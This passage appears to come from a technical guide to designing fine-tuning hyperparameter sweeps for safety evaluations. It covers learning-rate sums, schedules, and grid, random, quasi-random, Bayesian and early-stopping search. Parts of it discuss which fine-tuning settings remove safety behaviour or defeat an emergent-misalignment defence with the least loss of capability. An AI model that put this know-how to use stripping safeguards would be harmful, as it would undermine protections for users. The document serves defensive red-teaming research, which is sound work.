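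The rule fails at high learning rates. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, 100 steps bring the weight almost exactly to the minimum. Four steps at 2.5 have the same sum but leave the weight about five times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

Noise can make runs differ well before training diverges. Each batch gives a slightly different direction, and larger steps add more of this randomness to the weights. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) derives a formula for expected validation loss in which some terms depend on the sum of the learning rates and others on their squares. In the table above, the sum of squares is four times as large for the 64-step run as for the 256-step run. In the formula, noise from early steps counts less because later training has time to correct it. Noise from the last few steps stays in the weights, which is a good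 reason to lower the rate towards the end.

With Adam, the sum is not an exact measure of how far the weights move. Adam rescales each update using averages of recent gradients, and with common settings the average of their squares covers about 1,000 steps, regardless of the learning rate. Adam can therefore rescale updates differently in a 64-step run and a 1,024-step run with equal sums. The rule may still hold roughly, because Adam has its own smooth approximation at low learning rates. Sums for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't comparable, because LoRA's learning rate acts on different matrices.

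The rule also doesn't account for the data the model trains on. Luo and colleagues used new data at every step, while fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset. O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by comparing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 examples. They kept the total number of examples processed, the learning rate and the batch size the same, so the sums were about equal. The larger dataset gave a lower validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

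The main part of that study fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models and one smaller model on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight passes. Each length was a separate run with its own full schedule. Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two passes and then rose. On the harder tasks, it was 40% to 120% higher after eight passes, but the graded task score held steady or improved.

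General instruction-following got worse in about half the cases. Before fine-tuning, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. After full fine-tuning on one customer's support data, it scored 0.73 at two passes and 0.34 at eight. A team that stopped at the lowest validation loss would have missed most of that drop. Refusals also come from earlier training and might fade in the same way, so a safety sweep should probably include runs that continue past the lowest validation loss.

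### What the schedule changes

The sum of learning rates is most useful when a team has to change the schedule partway through a project. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a defence against emergent misalignment that penalizes changes in 20 internal features of the model. Their main runs made one pass over 5,900 examples in batches of 64, or about 92 steps, with the learning rate falling linearly from 7.5e-5 to zero. To study longer training, they switched to a constant rate of 3.75e-5, half the original starting rate, which kept the sum over the first pass at about 0.0035. A constant rate of 7.5e-5 would have doubled that sum.

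Ustaomeroglu and Qu made the change to keep update sizes roughly comparable, and say that their conclusions don't depend on it. In the longer runs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. One defended model gave misaligned answers to about 32% of the test prompts after two passes. But a second pass at a constant rate doubles both the sum of learning rates and the number of times the model sees each example, so we can't tell from this result which of the two mattered. A one-pass run with twice the learning rate would help separate their effects.

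Changing the schedule without adjusting the learning rate can help or hurt, depending on the rate. O'Neill and colleagues compared constant and cosine schedules for LoRA on Qwen3-8B, using two datasets and three batch sizes at each of four peak rates. At 1e-4, the constant schedule was better in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.0175 nats of validation loss. At 3e-4, the two schedules had nearly the same loss. At 1e-3, the best rate in their main sweep, the constant schedule was worse in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.0448 nats. At 3e-3, training with the constant schedule became unstable, and the final loss was 1.7 to 5.0 nats above the lowest loss in the same run.

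This pattern makes sense because the learning rates in the constant schedule add up to about twice as much as those in the decaying schedule. A run at 1e-4 hasn't moved far enough in one pass, so the extra movement helps. A run at 1e-3 has already moved far enough, so it benefits more from smaller steps at the end. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations. When the peak rate was fully tuned, decaying the learning rate over the whole run worked best, but at some fixed peak rates a shorter decay was better.

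Comparing two schedules at a single peak rate can favour either one, depending on the rate. It can also mislead a safety team about which rates are too high for an attacker to use, since a rate that wrecks the model under a constant schedule may produce a working attack under cosine decay.

Trying many schedules may still be a poor use of a small budget. The evidence comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, in which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They tried cosine decay with and without restarts, three lengths of warmup, and three cyclic schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the rate, and plotted alignment scores against training loss. If the schedule itself mattered, some runs should have had both a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score than others.

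The largest such difference was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale when measured with only 24 test questions, but it shrank to about two points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. On those 320 questions, models with lower training loss were less aligned, and the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 for one measure of alignment and 0.75 for another. In this experiment, the schedule seems to have affected alignment mainly by changing how well the model learned the bad advice.

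That evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and a single run by O'Neill and colleagues points the other way. They trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes at a constant rate and compared the result with a run whose rate decayed. The validation losses were similar (0.13 and 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with decay. The two findings may not conflict, because models with similar validation losses can differ in how closely they fit their training data. For a limited sweep, it seems reasonable to use one decaying schedule throughout, record the final training loss of every run, and repeat one or two important settings with a constant rate.

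### Why the midpoint is not a shorter run

When the learning rate decays, a checkpoint saved halfway through a 1,024-step run doesn't give the result of a 512-step run, because the schedule depends on the planned length from the start, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. With cosine decay from 1e-4, the learning rate at step 512 is still 5e-5 in the longer run but has reached zero in the shorter one. The learning rates up to that step also sum to about 0.042 in the longer run, compared with 0.026 in the shorter one. The checkpoint has therefore moved further from the starting weights but hasn't had the small final steps that reduce noise. It is still worth testing, because an attacker could produce the same model by stopping there, but a team should label it as step 512 of a 1,024-step run.

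With a constant learning rate, the checkpoint at step 512 is the same as the end of a 512-step run, so one long run can supply all five lengths. A team can keep most of this saving and still end each run with a decay. It trains one model at a constant rate, saves a checkpoint shortly before each length, and continues from each checkpoint in a short separate run that lowers the rate to zero. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tests this approach in pretraining and focuses on decays that take up 10% or 20% of the run. If the last 20% of each run is decay, the five lengths take about 1,216 steps in total instead of 1,984.

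The method has drawbacks for a safety sweep. All five results share the same early training, so an unlucky data order can affect all of them. The evaluations still take just as long, and the best peak rate may depend on the planned length. Separate runs are simpler, and they add little to the total time when evaluation takes up most of it.

### A partial grid of rates and lengths

The best learning rate often falls as training gets longer, because low rates have time to catch up. Finding the best rate at one length and using it at all the others saves runs, but that rate may be too high for longer training. *TLoRA+* (2026) gives an example with two small models. At 2e-4 the validation loss fell quickly and then rose again as the models overfitted, while at 5e-5 training was too slow to finish within the planned steps. The best of the three rates was 1e-4, but 5e-5 might have been best in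 a longer run.

*Neurograf v1* (2026) reports a short learning-rate sweep for fine-tuning a family of Romanian-first language models. The highest rate gave the lowest loss, but the lower rates were closing part of the gap. The production run lasted 5,333 steps, more than five times as long as the sweep. It still used the highest rate, but the paper treats that rate's advantage in the sweep as an upper limit on its expected advantage in production.

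Testing every rate at every length avoids the problem but takes more compute. Five rates and five lengths require 25 runs and 5 × 1,984, or 9,920, steps. A partial grid tests all five rates at 256 steps, which takes 1,280 steps in total, and only the three middle rates at the other four lengths, which takes another 5,184. The total is 17 runs and 6,464 steps, about a third fewer steps than the full grid.

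The table gives the sum of learning rates for each combination, in thousandths, assuming cosine decay to zero. Brackets mark the eight combinations that the partial grid leaves out.

| Peak rate | 64 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e-5 | (1.0) | (1.9) | 3.8 | (7.7) | (15.4) |
| 1e-4 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 25.6 | 51.2 |
| 3e-4 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 76.8 | 153.6 |
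| 1e-3 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| 3e-3 | (96) | (192) | 384 | (768) | (1,536) |

The team can fairly safely skip the lowest rate at 64 and 128 steps. Those runs have the smallest sums in the table, and if 256 steps at that rate barely change the model, fewer steps are unlikely to change it more. It is also reasonable to skip the highest rate at 512 and 1,024 steps if the 256-step run at that rate has already broken the model. If it hasn't, the team should run the longer lengths too.

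A sweep could miss a fast attack that combines the highest learning rate with very short training. In O'Neill and colleagues' constant-rate runs at 3e-3, a mid-training checkpoint sometimes looked competitive before the loss got much worse. A model that is useless after 256 steps might therefore be harmful and still coherent after 64. Checking this takes only 64 more training steps and an evaluation.

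The partial grid's most serious omission is long training at low rates. A 1,024-step run at 3e-5 has a learning-rate sum of 15.4 thousandths, close to the 12.8 of the 256-step run at 1e-4, but the two may give different results. With 5,000 examples and a batch size of 16, the longer run goes through the data about three times, while the shorter one doesn't finish one pass. The longer run also takes smaller, less noisy steps, so it might remove a safety behaviour with less damage to the model's general ability, which is what an attacker would want.

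Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, can fail in a related way. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four such models on chemistry questions whose answers included no separate reasoning, and the models often stopped producing valid reasoning. This happened with LoRA at a peak rate of 1e-5, a third of the lowest rate in the grid above. Twist and colleagues describe the loss as progressive, and tested their models every 100 steps for about 2,000 steps. A single test after 256 steps at a low rate could therefore understate how much a longer run would change the model.

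It therefore seems worth adding the lowest rate at 1,024 steps and the highest rate at 64. The grid then has 19 runs totaling 7,552 steps, 2,368 fewer than the full grid. Testing a defended and an undefended model would take 38 runs with one seed each. The full grid would take 50, which is more than the team's 48. Skipping the other six combinations on both models saves about 77 minutes of training at the speed assumed earlier, and eight hours of evaluation if each one takes 40 minutes.

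The edge rule also applies to training length. If harmfulness at 3e-5 is still rising at 1,024 steps, the team can report how harmful the model has become by that point but can't conclude that the rate is safe. The next length, 2,048 steps, would take more compute than all five earlier lengths at that rate combined. A team that doesn't have the compute should state the limit on training length next to the limit on learning rate.

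## Grid, random and quasi-random search

The partial grid in the previous section varied only the learning rate and the number of steps. Batch size, warmup and LoRA rank may also affect how much safety training a model loses, but adding them to the grid would quickly use up the budget. Testing two values of each would multiply the 19 combinations by eight, to 152.

A grid search works like this:

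1. Choose a few values for each setting.
2. List every combination of those values.
3. Train and evaluate a model for each combination.

A random search replaces the list with independent draws:

1. Choose a range for each setting, with a logarithmic scale for the learning rate.
2. For each run, draw a value of every setting at random from its range.
3. Train and evaluate a model with those values.

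A grid that spreads $N$ runs evenly over $d$ settings tests only $N^{1/d}$ values of each. With 64 runs and three settings, that is four values per setting. A random search with 64 runs tests 64 different values of the learning rate and of every other continuous setting.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued that the difference between grid and random search matters because usually only a few settings have much effect. In their example, there are nine runs and two settings, one of which hardly affects the result. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important setting three times each, while nine random draws test nine values of it. The grid's repeats give some idea of how much results vary at one value, but they are an inefficient way to find that out.

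Suppose the team with 48 runs gives 24 to each model and varies four settings. A grid could have three learning rates and two values of each other setting. If the rates are a decade apart and centered in a three-decade range, there is a 60% chance that one of them falls in a half-decade basin whose position is unknown. With 24 random learning rates, the chance is almost 99%. The chance that at least one random run falls in the basin and also has a second setting in the better half of its range is still 88%.

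### Bergstra and Bengio's experiments

Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid searches that Larochelle and colleagues had published in 2007. The grid searches averaged 100 runs per task to tune small neural networks on eight image tasks, such as recognizing rotated handwritten digits. Bergstra and Bengio trained networks at 256 random settings for each task. Because the draws were independent, they could treat the 256 runs as 32 searches of eight runs each and see how much the best result depended on luck.

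With seven settings to tune, random searches of eight runs matched or beat the grid searches. When image preprocessing choices brought the number of settings to nine, random search needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently. Random searches of 64 or more runs in this larger space found better networks than the smaller space had produced.

To find out why, they fitted a statistical model that estimated how strongly accuracy responded to each setting. Only one to four of the seven settings mattered much, depending on the task. The learning rate was important on every task, but the others varied, so no single grid would have been efficient for all eight tasks. Even a grid with four values for each of four settings would have taken 256 runs.

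Random search did less well against expert tuning. Larochelle and colleagues had tuned a more complicated type of network, with up to 32 settings, by combining small grids with manual adjustment, using an average of 41 runs per task. Random searches of 128 runs found a better network on one task, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three.

The eight-run result comes from small networks trained from scratch for accuracy, so it may not carry over to fine-tuning or to safety. The argument about repeated values should still apply, as long as only a few settings matter.

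### How many random runs are enough

The chance that a random search finds a good setting is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the fraction of the search space that counts as good. One random run misses that part with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one run hits it is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the best 5% of settings, 59 runs give $1-0.95^{59}$, or just over 95%.

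| Fraction that counts as good | Runs for a 95% chance | Chance with 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | 92% |
| 5% | 59 | 71% |
| 1% | 299 | 21% |

The formula doesn't include the number of settings, which can make random search look better than it is. Adding a setting that matters usually reduces the fraction of combinations that are good. If four settings each have to be in the better half of their range, only one combination in 16 is good, and it takes 47 random runs to have a 95% chance of trying at least one good combination.

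The formula also gives only the rank of the best setting found, and a setting in the top 5% can still score far below the maximum. If an attack's harmfulness score is spread evenly between 10 and 20 across the search space, any setting in the top 5% scores within half a point of the maximum. If instead 1% of settings score 80 and the rest are spread as before, a search with 59 runs still has a 95% chance of reaching the top 5%, but it has a 55% chance of missing every setting that scores 80. A team could then report a maximum of about 20 when the true one is 80.

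Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, give a formula for how much one more random run should improve the best score. In their example, after 24 runs, the expected gain from another run is about 0.015 points if all scores lie between 10 and 20, and about 0.5 if there is a rare peak at 80. They also show how to estimate the gain from the scores already observed, but this estimate can't account for a peak that no run has hit. Its guarantee is also too loose for a small sweep, because for accuracies between 0 and 1, the bound on the error stays above 1 until a search has about 190 runs.

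### When a grid is better

When tuning only one setting, a grid never repeats a value, and its even spacing becomes an advantage. Suppose the learning-rate range is 1e-5 to 1e-2 and the basin is half a decade wide. The team can divide the range into six half-decade slices and test the middle of each: 1.8e-5, 5.6e-5, 1.8e-4, 5.6e-4, 1.8e-3 and 5.6e-3. One of these rates always falls in the basin, and a grid with the same spacing that included the endpoints would need seven rates instead of six.

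A random learning rate has a one-in-six chance of landing in the basin. The probability that at least one of six random runs lands there is therefore $1-(5/6)^6$, or about 67%, and it takes 17 runs to reach 95%.

A grid also works well for tuning the learning rate and training length together. With 24 runs, a team could divide the range of rates into six equal slices and the range of lengths into four, then test the midpoint of each combination. If the good region is one slice wide in each dimension, this grid always hits it, while 24 random runs hit it 64% of the time.

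The good region probably won't be a rectangle, because a low rate with many steps can have a similar effect to a high rate with few. This shouldn't hurt the grid much. Bergstra and Bengio explain that grids do worst when the good region is long and parallel to an axis, because several runs then test nearly the same thing. In the previous section's table of five rates and five lengths, the learning rate summed over all steps is different for each of the 25 combinations, so none is an exact repeat even if only that sum matters.

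A grid is the better choice when the sweep covers only learning rate and step count. It also lets the team compare learning rates at one training length, or training lengths at one rate, with everything else fixed. Random search makes more sense when there are several nuisance settings and the team doesn't know which ones matter.

A sweep can combine the two, using a grid for the learning rate and random draws for the nuisance settings. This makes the learning-rate curve noisier, because neighbouring runs also differ in batch size, warmup and other settings. For comparisons between conditions, Bergstra and Bengio recommend drawing one set of random values for the nuisance settings and using it for every condition. The team would attack the defended and undefended models with the same 24 combinations, so that the draws don't favour either model.

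### Quasi-random sequences

Random points often bunch together and leave gaps. A quasi-random sequence spreads the points more evenly, without repeating values the way a grid does. *Quasi-random search*, a chapter of Google's tuning playbook, calls it "jittered, shuffled grid search."

The Halton sequence is a common example:

1. Give each setting its own prime number, such as 2 for the learning rate and 3 for the warmup.
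2. For each run, write the run's number in the base of that prime.
3. Reverse the digits and put them after the point, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1.
4. Use the value that lies that fraction of the way along the setting's range.

Run 6, for example, is 110 in base 2. Reversing the digits gives 0.011, which is 3/8. On a logarithmic scale from 1e-5 to 1e-2, the learning rate three eighths of the way along is 1.3e-4. These are the first six runs, with a warmup of between 0% and 30% of the steps:

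| Run | Base-2 fraction | Learning rate | Base-3 fraction | Warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3.2e-4 | 1/3 | 10% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5.6e-5 | 2/3 | 20% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.8e-3 | 1/9 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 2.4e-5 | 4/9 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7.5e-4 | 7/9 | 23.3% |
| 6 | 3/8 | 1.3e-4 | 2/9 | 6.7% |

Six runs test six different learning rates and six different warmups, and each new run goes into a gap left by the earlier ones. After six runs, the top quarter of the learning-rate range is still empty, but run 7 falls in the middle of it.

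A team that knows the number of runs in advance can use the Hammersley sequence instead. It spaces the values of one setting evenly and uses the Halton method for the others. With six runs, its learning rates are the six midpoints from the grid above. Latin hypercube sampling divides each range into as many slices as there are runs, draws one random value from each slice, then shuffles the values so that the settings combine at random.

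This is how often six runs of each method hit the half-decade basin, averaged over its possible positions:

| Method | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced grid | 100% |
| Hammersley | 100% |
| Halton, first six points | 90% |
| Latin hypercube | 83% |
| Random | 67% |

Halton and Hammersley sequences work less well with many settings, because later settings use larger primes and their values only become evenly spread once the number of runs exceeds the prime. In *Critical Hyper-Parameters*, Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) therefore advise putting the most important settings first. They recommend a version of Hammersley that scrambles the digits and then shifts all the points by the same random amount, wrapping any point that leaves the range around to the other end.

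In tests on small language models with five settings, scrambled Hammersley sampling and Latin hypercube sampling both beat random search at every budget. Latin hypercube sampling did better with fewer than 11 runs, and scrambled Hammersley did better with more.

The advantage varied a lot. With three settings, very wide ranges and 5 to 12 runs, random search would have needed about 350% more runs to match scrambled Hammersley. With 25 to 145 runs, it would have needed only about 13% more. When the ranges were already narrow and the budget was less than 48 runs, random search's best result beat scrambled Hammersley's more often than the reverse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The benefit was also small in Bergstra and Bengio's simulations, in which a search had to find a hidden target covering 1% of the space. The Sobol sequence, another quasi-random method, beat random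 search by a few percentage points, and Latin hypercube sampling did no better than random search.

Quasi-random search is therefore an easy improvement, though sometimes a small one. It is most useful for small sweeps over wide ranges, which safety teams often run. If the software doesn't support it, Google suggests ordinary random search as a slightly less efficient substitute.

### Bayesian search

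None of these methods uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Bayesian search does. One widely used version is the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes in detail:

1. Train and evaluate models at some random settings. Optuna, a common tuning library, starts with ten.
2. Rank all the results so far and split them into a small better group and a larger worse group. The original version puts the best 15% in the better group.
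3. Place a smooth bump over each tested setting and add up the bumps in each group, along with a very wide one that covers the whole range. This gives two curves that show where good and bad results are concentrated.
4. Draw candidate settings from the better group's curve.
5. For each candidate, divide the height of the better group's curve by the height of the worse group's, and run the candidate with the highest ratio.
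6. Add the result to the list and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose that after ten runs the two most harmful results came from learning rates of 3e-4 and 1e-3. At 5e-4, the better group's curve might have a height of 0.6 and the worse group's 0.2, a ratio of 3. At 1e-4, the heights might be 0.1 and 0.4, a ratio of 0.25. The search would run 5e-4 next because its ratio is higher.

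Bayesian optimization can find a very good result in far fewer runs than random search. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, report a competition on 60 tuning problems in which each method had 16 rounds of eight runs. Random search would have needed 3.7 times as many runs to match a standard TPE package, and 121 times as many to match the winning entry. The organizers had set out to show that Bayesian methods are better, and the problems used classical machine-learning models that run without a GPU, so the ratios may be quite different for fine-tuning.

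Google is more sceptical of adaptive methods. Its playbook says they rarely beat a quasi-random search with twice the budget, especially when many runs happen at once. Google presents this as anecdotal and acknowledges in a footnote that the best Bayesian methods can "crush" random search with twice the budget on some problems. The number of rounds probably explains part of the disagreement. If a team launches all 24 runs together, a Bayesian search has no results to learn from, so it is no better than its starting points.

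In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested TPE on a task closer to fine-tuning, in which they tuned 14 settings of a small language model trained from scratch. Each search had 24 hours of GPU time, with three repeats. TPE reached an average loss of 0.977 bits per byte, compared with 0.987 for random search. Part of its advantage came from learning which settings made the GPU run out of memory, which happened in 11% of TPE's runs and 56% of random search's.

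TPE's values for each setting were also about 28% less spread out than random search's. This is a problem for a team that wants to know how harm changes with the learning rate, because most runs end up near the best result found so far. If a 24-run search over three decades made ten random runs and placed the other 14 within one decade, any given half-decade outside that decade would have a 16% chance of containing no runs. The average score across runs would also overstate the harm from a typical setting, because the search favors harmful settings.

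The search can also settle in the wrong area. When Watanabe tested TPE on a mathematical function with several low points, it found the lowest area after about 100 evaluations with one rule for the size of the better group, and after around 500 with another. A Bayesian search that finds no harmful setting is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly if it tried only a few dozen settings.

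Bayesian search also makes it harder to change the question afterwards. If a team searches for the most harmful model and later wants the most harmful one that can still do mathematics, the runs may be in the wrong part of the range. Evenly spread runs can answer both questions without retraining if the team saved the models or measured both abilities.

A Bayesian search is a good way to look for a setting that breaks a defence, and one such setting is enough to disprove a claim that none exists. A grid or quasi-random search is better for measuring a response curve or comparing a defended and an undefended model across the same settings. If the team uses both, it should keep the Bayesian runs out of the averages and mark them separately on any plot.

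## Refining a coarse sweep and stopping weak runs early

A team can use early results to guide later runs without Bayesian search. It can test widely spaced learning rates and then add new ones near the best, or start many runs and stop the weak ones before they finish. Both approaches save compute, but stopping runs early works only if their early results predict their final ones.

### From a coarse grid to a fine one

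A coarse-to-fine search over learning rates works like this:

1. Test rates half a decade apart over the whole range, all at the same training length.
2. Apply the edge rule if the best rate is at either end.
3. Take the best rate and its two neighbours, which now bracket the peak.
4. Test the two rates halfway between the best rate and its neighbours on a logarithmic scale.
5. Stop when the expected gain from another rate is smaller than the variation between seeds, and use the remaining runs for repeats.

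In Lee and colleagues' results for LoRA on Gemma at a batch size of 64, accuracy on a half-decade grid was 17.54% at 2e-4, 20.46% at 6.3e-4 and 13.33% at 2e-3. The two halfway rates, 3.6e-4 and 1.1e-3, gave 19.73% and 19.83%, both lower than the accuracy at 6.3e-4. Over a three-decade range, running the coarse grid and then the two halfway rates around its best point takes nine runs (seven coarse and two fine), while a full grid with the finer spacing takes 13.

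To estimate whether some untested rate would do better, the team can fit a parabola through the best point and its neighbours. Let $x_0$ be the base-10 logarithm of the best rate, $h$ the spacing in decades, $y_0$ the best score, and $y_-$ and $y_+$ the scores at the next lower and higher rates. The parabola peaks at

$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{h}{2} \times \frac{y_- - y_+}{y_- - 2y_0 + y_+}$$

If the neighbours have equal scores, the peak is exactly at $x_0$. Otherwise, it shifts towards the better neighbour, and it shifts further when the curve is flatter. For the three finer Gemma points, the shift is

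$$\frac{0.25}{2} \times \frac{19.73 - 19.83}{19.73 - 40.92 + 19.83} = 0.125 \times \frac{-0.10}{-1.36} \approx 0.009 \text{ decades}$$

Since $10^{0.009}$ is about 1.02, the estimated best rate is 2% higher than 6.3e-4. The parabola predicts that moving there would raise accuracy by 0.001 points.

No realistic number of runs could detect that gain. The standard deviation of single runs was 0.79 points at 6.3e-4 and 0.91 at 1.1e-3, so each score, an average of three runs, has a standard error of about half a point. If the score at 1.1e-3 were half a point higher, the estimated peak would be 22% above the middle rate, and if it were half a point lower, the peak would be 6% below. The next runs should therefore repeat the rates already tested.

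The parabola is less reliable when the points are further apart. A fit to the half-decade results puts the peak at about 5e-4 and predicts 18.2% accuracy at 1.1e-3, where the measured accuracy was 19.8%. The real curve is fairly flat near the top and then drops steeply at high rates, which a symmetrical parabola can't match. Fitting a parabola is a good way to decide whether to do another run, but a team shouldn't report the fitted peak as the best learning rate.

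### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving saves compute by training most settings only briefly:

1. Start many runs with different settings and train each for a short time.
2. Evaluate them all and keep the best half, third or quarter.
3. Train the survivors two, three or four times as long, to match the fraction kept.
4. Repeat until the last survivors reach full length.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that starts 81 runs and keeps the best third after each round. If one unit is 1/81 of a full run, the rounds train 81 runs for 1 unit each, 27 for 3, 9 for 9, 3 for 27 and 1 for 81. Each round uses 81 units if the runs restart from scratch, so the whole search takes as much training as five full runs. Continuing the survivors from saved checkpoints reduces the total to less than four.

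The compute for five full runs could also be used to train five settings to the end. The better choice depends on how quickly scores settle and how much the final scores differ. Li and colleagues explain that two runs are certain to be in the right order only once each score is within a certain distance of its final value, namely half the gap between the two final scores. If two settings will end 0.4 points apart, for example, both scores have to be within 0.2 points of their final values.

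Hyperband avoids having to guess by running successive halving several times, from many short starts to a few full runs. This is its plan for the same example:

| Settings started | First evaluation | Settings trained to full length | Training cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | after 1/81 of a run | 1 | 5 |
| 27 | after 1/27 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | after 1/9 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | after 1/3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | at the end | 5 | 5 |

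In total, Hyperband tries 128 settings using as much training as 21 full runs. In Li and colleagues' tests on three image datasets, it was more than 20 times faster than random search. Repeating only its most aggressive version, which starts the most settings on short runs, did even better on two of the datasets. On a smaller problem with handwritten digits, the second most aggressive version was best, and Hyperband came close.

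The image experiments searched learning rates from 5e-5 to 5, five orders of magnitude, and searched other hyperparameters over equally wide ranges. Many of the combinations were probably so bad that a short run could rule them out. A team that searches two or three orders of magnitude around a known good rate will probably save less compute by stopping runs early.

### ASHA

Ordinary halving finishes each round before it starts the next, so a slow run can leave the other machines idle (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, 2024). *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Liam Li et al., 2018) introduces ASHA, an asynchronous version that removes this wait. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a run that is in the top third of its round's results so far and hasn't yet moved up. The machine trains that run further if there is one, and otherwise starts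 a new random setting.

With 25 machines, ASHA tested over 1,000 settings for an image network in just over 40 minutes, and found a good one in about the time it takes to train a single model. With 500 machines, it tuned a small language model about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's tuning service, but Vizier ran without its own early stopping because of a bug.

ASHA sometimes promotes a run that wouldn't be in the top third once all the results were in. Li and colleagues estimate that this happens to about $\sqrt{n}$ of the first $n$ runs. That is about 32 of the 333 runs promoted from 1,000, but about five of the eight promoted from 24, although the estimate is rough for so few runs. A team with one or two accelerators also has little idle time to save, so ordinary halving is probably a better choice.

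The paper's default settings don't suit short fine-tuning runs either. They allow a first evaluation after 1/256 of full training, which is step four of a 1,024-step run, when warmup may have barely begun.

### What a schedule costs

Suppose the team attacks each of its two models with 24 settings and a full length of 1,024 steps. For each model, it trains all 24 for 128 steps, continues the best 12 to 256, the best six to 512 and the best three to 1,024. If each survivor continues from its checkpoint, the total is

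$$24 \times 128 + 12 \times 128 + 6 \times 256 + 3 \times 512 = 7{,}680 \text{ steps}$$

Training all 24 runs to the end would take 24,576 steps, so halving saves 69% of the steps. If the surviving runs have to restart from the beginning in each round, halving takes 12,288 steps and saves 50%.

But halving needs 45 evaluations instead of 24. These are the total hours for one model, at the training speed assumed earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model:

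| Plan | Training only | With 8-minute evaluations | With 40-minute evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 full-length runs | 6.7 | 9.9 | 22.7 |
| Halving, continuing from checkpoints | 2.1 | 8.1 | 32.1 |
| Halving, restarting every round | 3.4 | 9.4 | 33.4 |
| Halving from checkpoints, with a 2-minute test before the last round | 2.1 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

With 40-minute evaluations, successive halving takes longer than training every run to the end. It saves time only if the team uses a much shorter test in the early rounds and keeps the full evaluation for the last three runs. A two-minute test covers fewer prompts, so the team will sometimes drop the wrong run when two scores are close.

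### Why early rankings can be wrong

Short runs favour high learning rates. The one-weight model from earlier shows why when random noise with a standard deviation of one is added to each computed direction. The model has a curvature of one, and its weight starts at a distance of one from the minimum. After 64 steps, the weight is typically 0.23 from the minimum at a rate of 0.1 and 0.53 at a rate of 0.01. After 512 steps, the higher rate still leaves it at 0.23, because the noise keeps moving it, while the lower rate has brought it to 0.07. A team that compared the two after 64 steps would drop the rate that does better by step 512. The Hyperband paper lists this as an open problem, since settings that converge slowly sometimes produce the best models.

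Decaying schedules make early comparisons harder still, because a paused run hasn't yet taken the small steps at the end of its schedule. At step 128 of a 1,024-step cosine run, the learning rate is still at 96% of its peak. The team could instead give each run a complete 128-step schedule, but the runs with low learning rates will have barely changed the model's weights, and the runs that are kept have to start again with a longer schedule.

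Some settings have no effect until late in training. The Hyperband image experiments varied how many times the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten during training, from zero to three. On two of the datasets, a full run took 30,000 steps, and even with three drops the first came at step 7,500. Runs that differed only in this setting were therefore the same until then, and any earlier choice between them was random.

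Li and colleagues also left the number of passes over the data out of their search, because it conflicts with a method that sets training length itself. The same problem arises in a sweep meant to measure how harm changes with the number of steps. If the team stops most runs early, it has few results at the longer lengths, and those come only from settings that looked good at the start.

### Tests on language models

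Recent tests of early stopping on language models are fairly encouraging, at least for task performance. *ALTO* (Zuo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains many LoRA settings at once. After 5% of the steps, it keeps the quarter with the lowest validation loss and stops the rest. In the paper's tests, the setting that finished best was always among those kept. With 60 settings, this rule takes as much training as about 17 full runs (60 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.95). The paper's reported speed-up of up to 13.8 times also depends on training several LoRA adapters together on one copy of the model.

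Many of the settings in the sweep were poor, which makes early stopping easier. On school mathematics problems, the median setting reached 4% accuracy on one model and 31% on another, while the best reached 42.8% and 73.9%. After a coarse-to-fine search, however, the remaining candidates may be within a percentage point of each other, and 5% of training probably won't be enough to separate them.

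In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that runs could be usefully ranked after roughly 20–30% of training. They also used their saved results to simulate several search methods, including ASHA and BOHB (which combines Hyperband with Bayesian search), and found that adaptive methods could beat random search when the budget was large enough.

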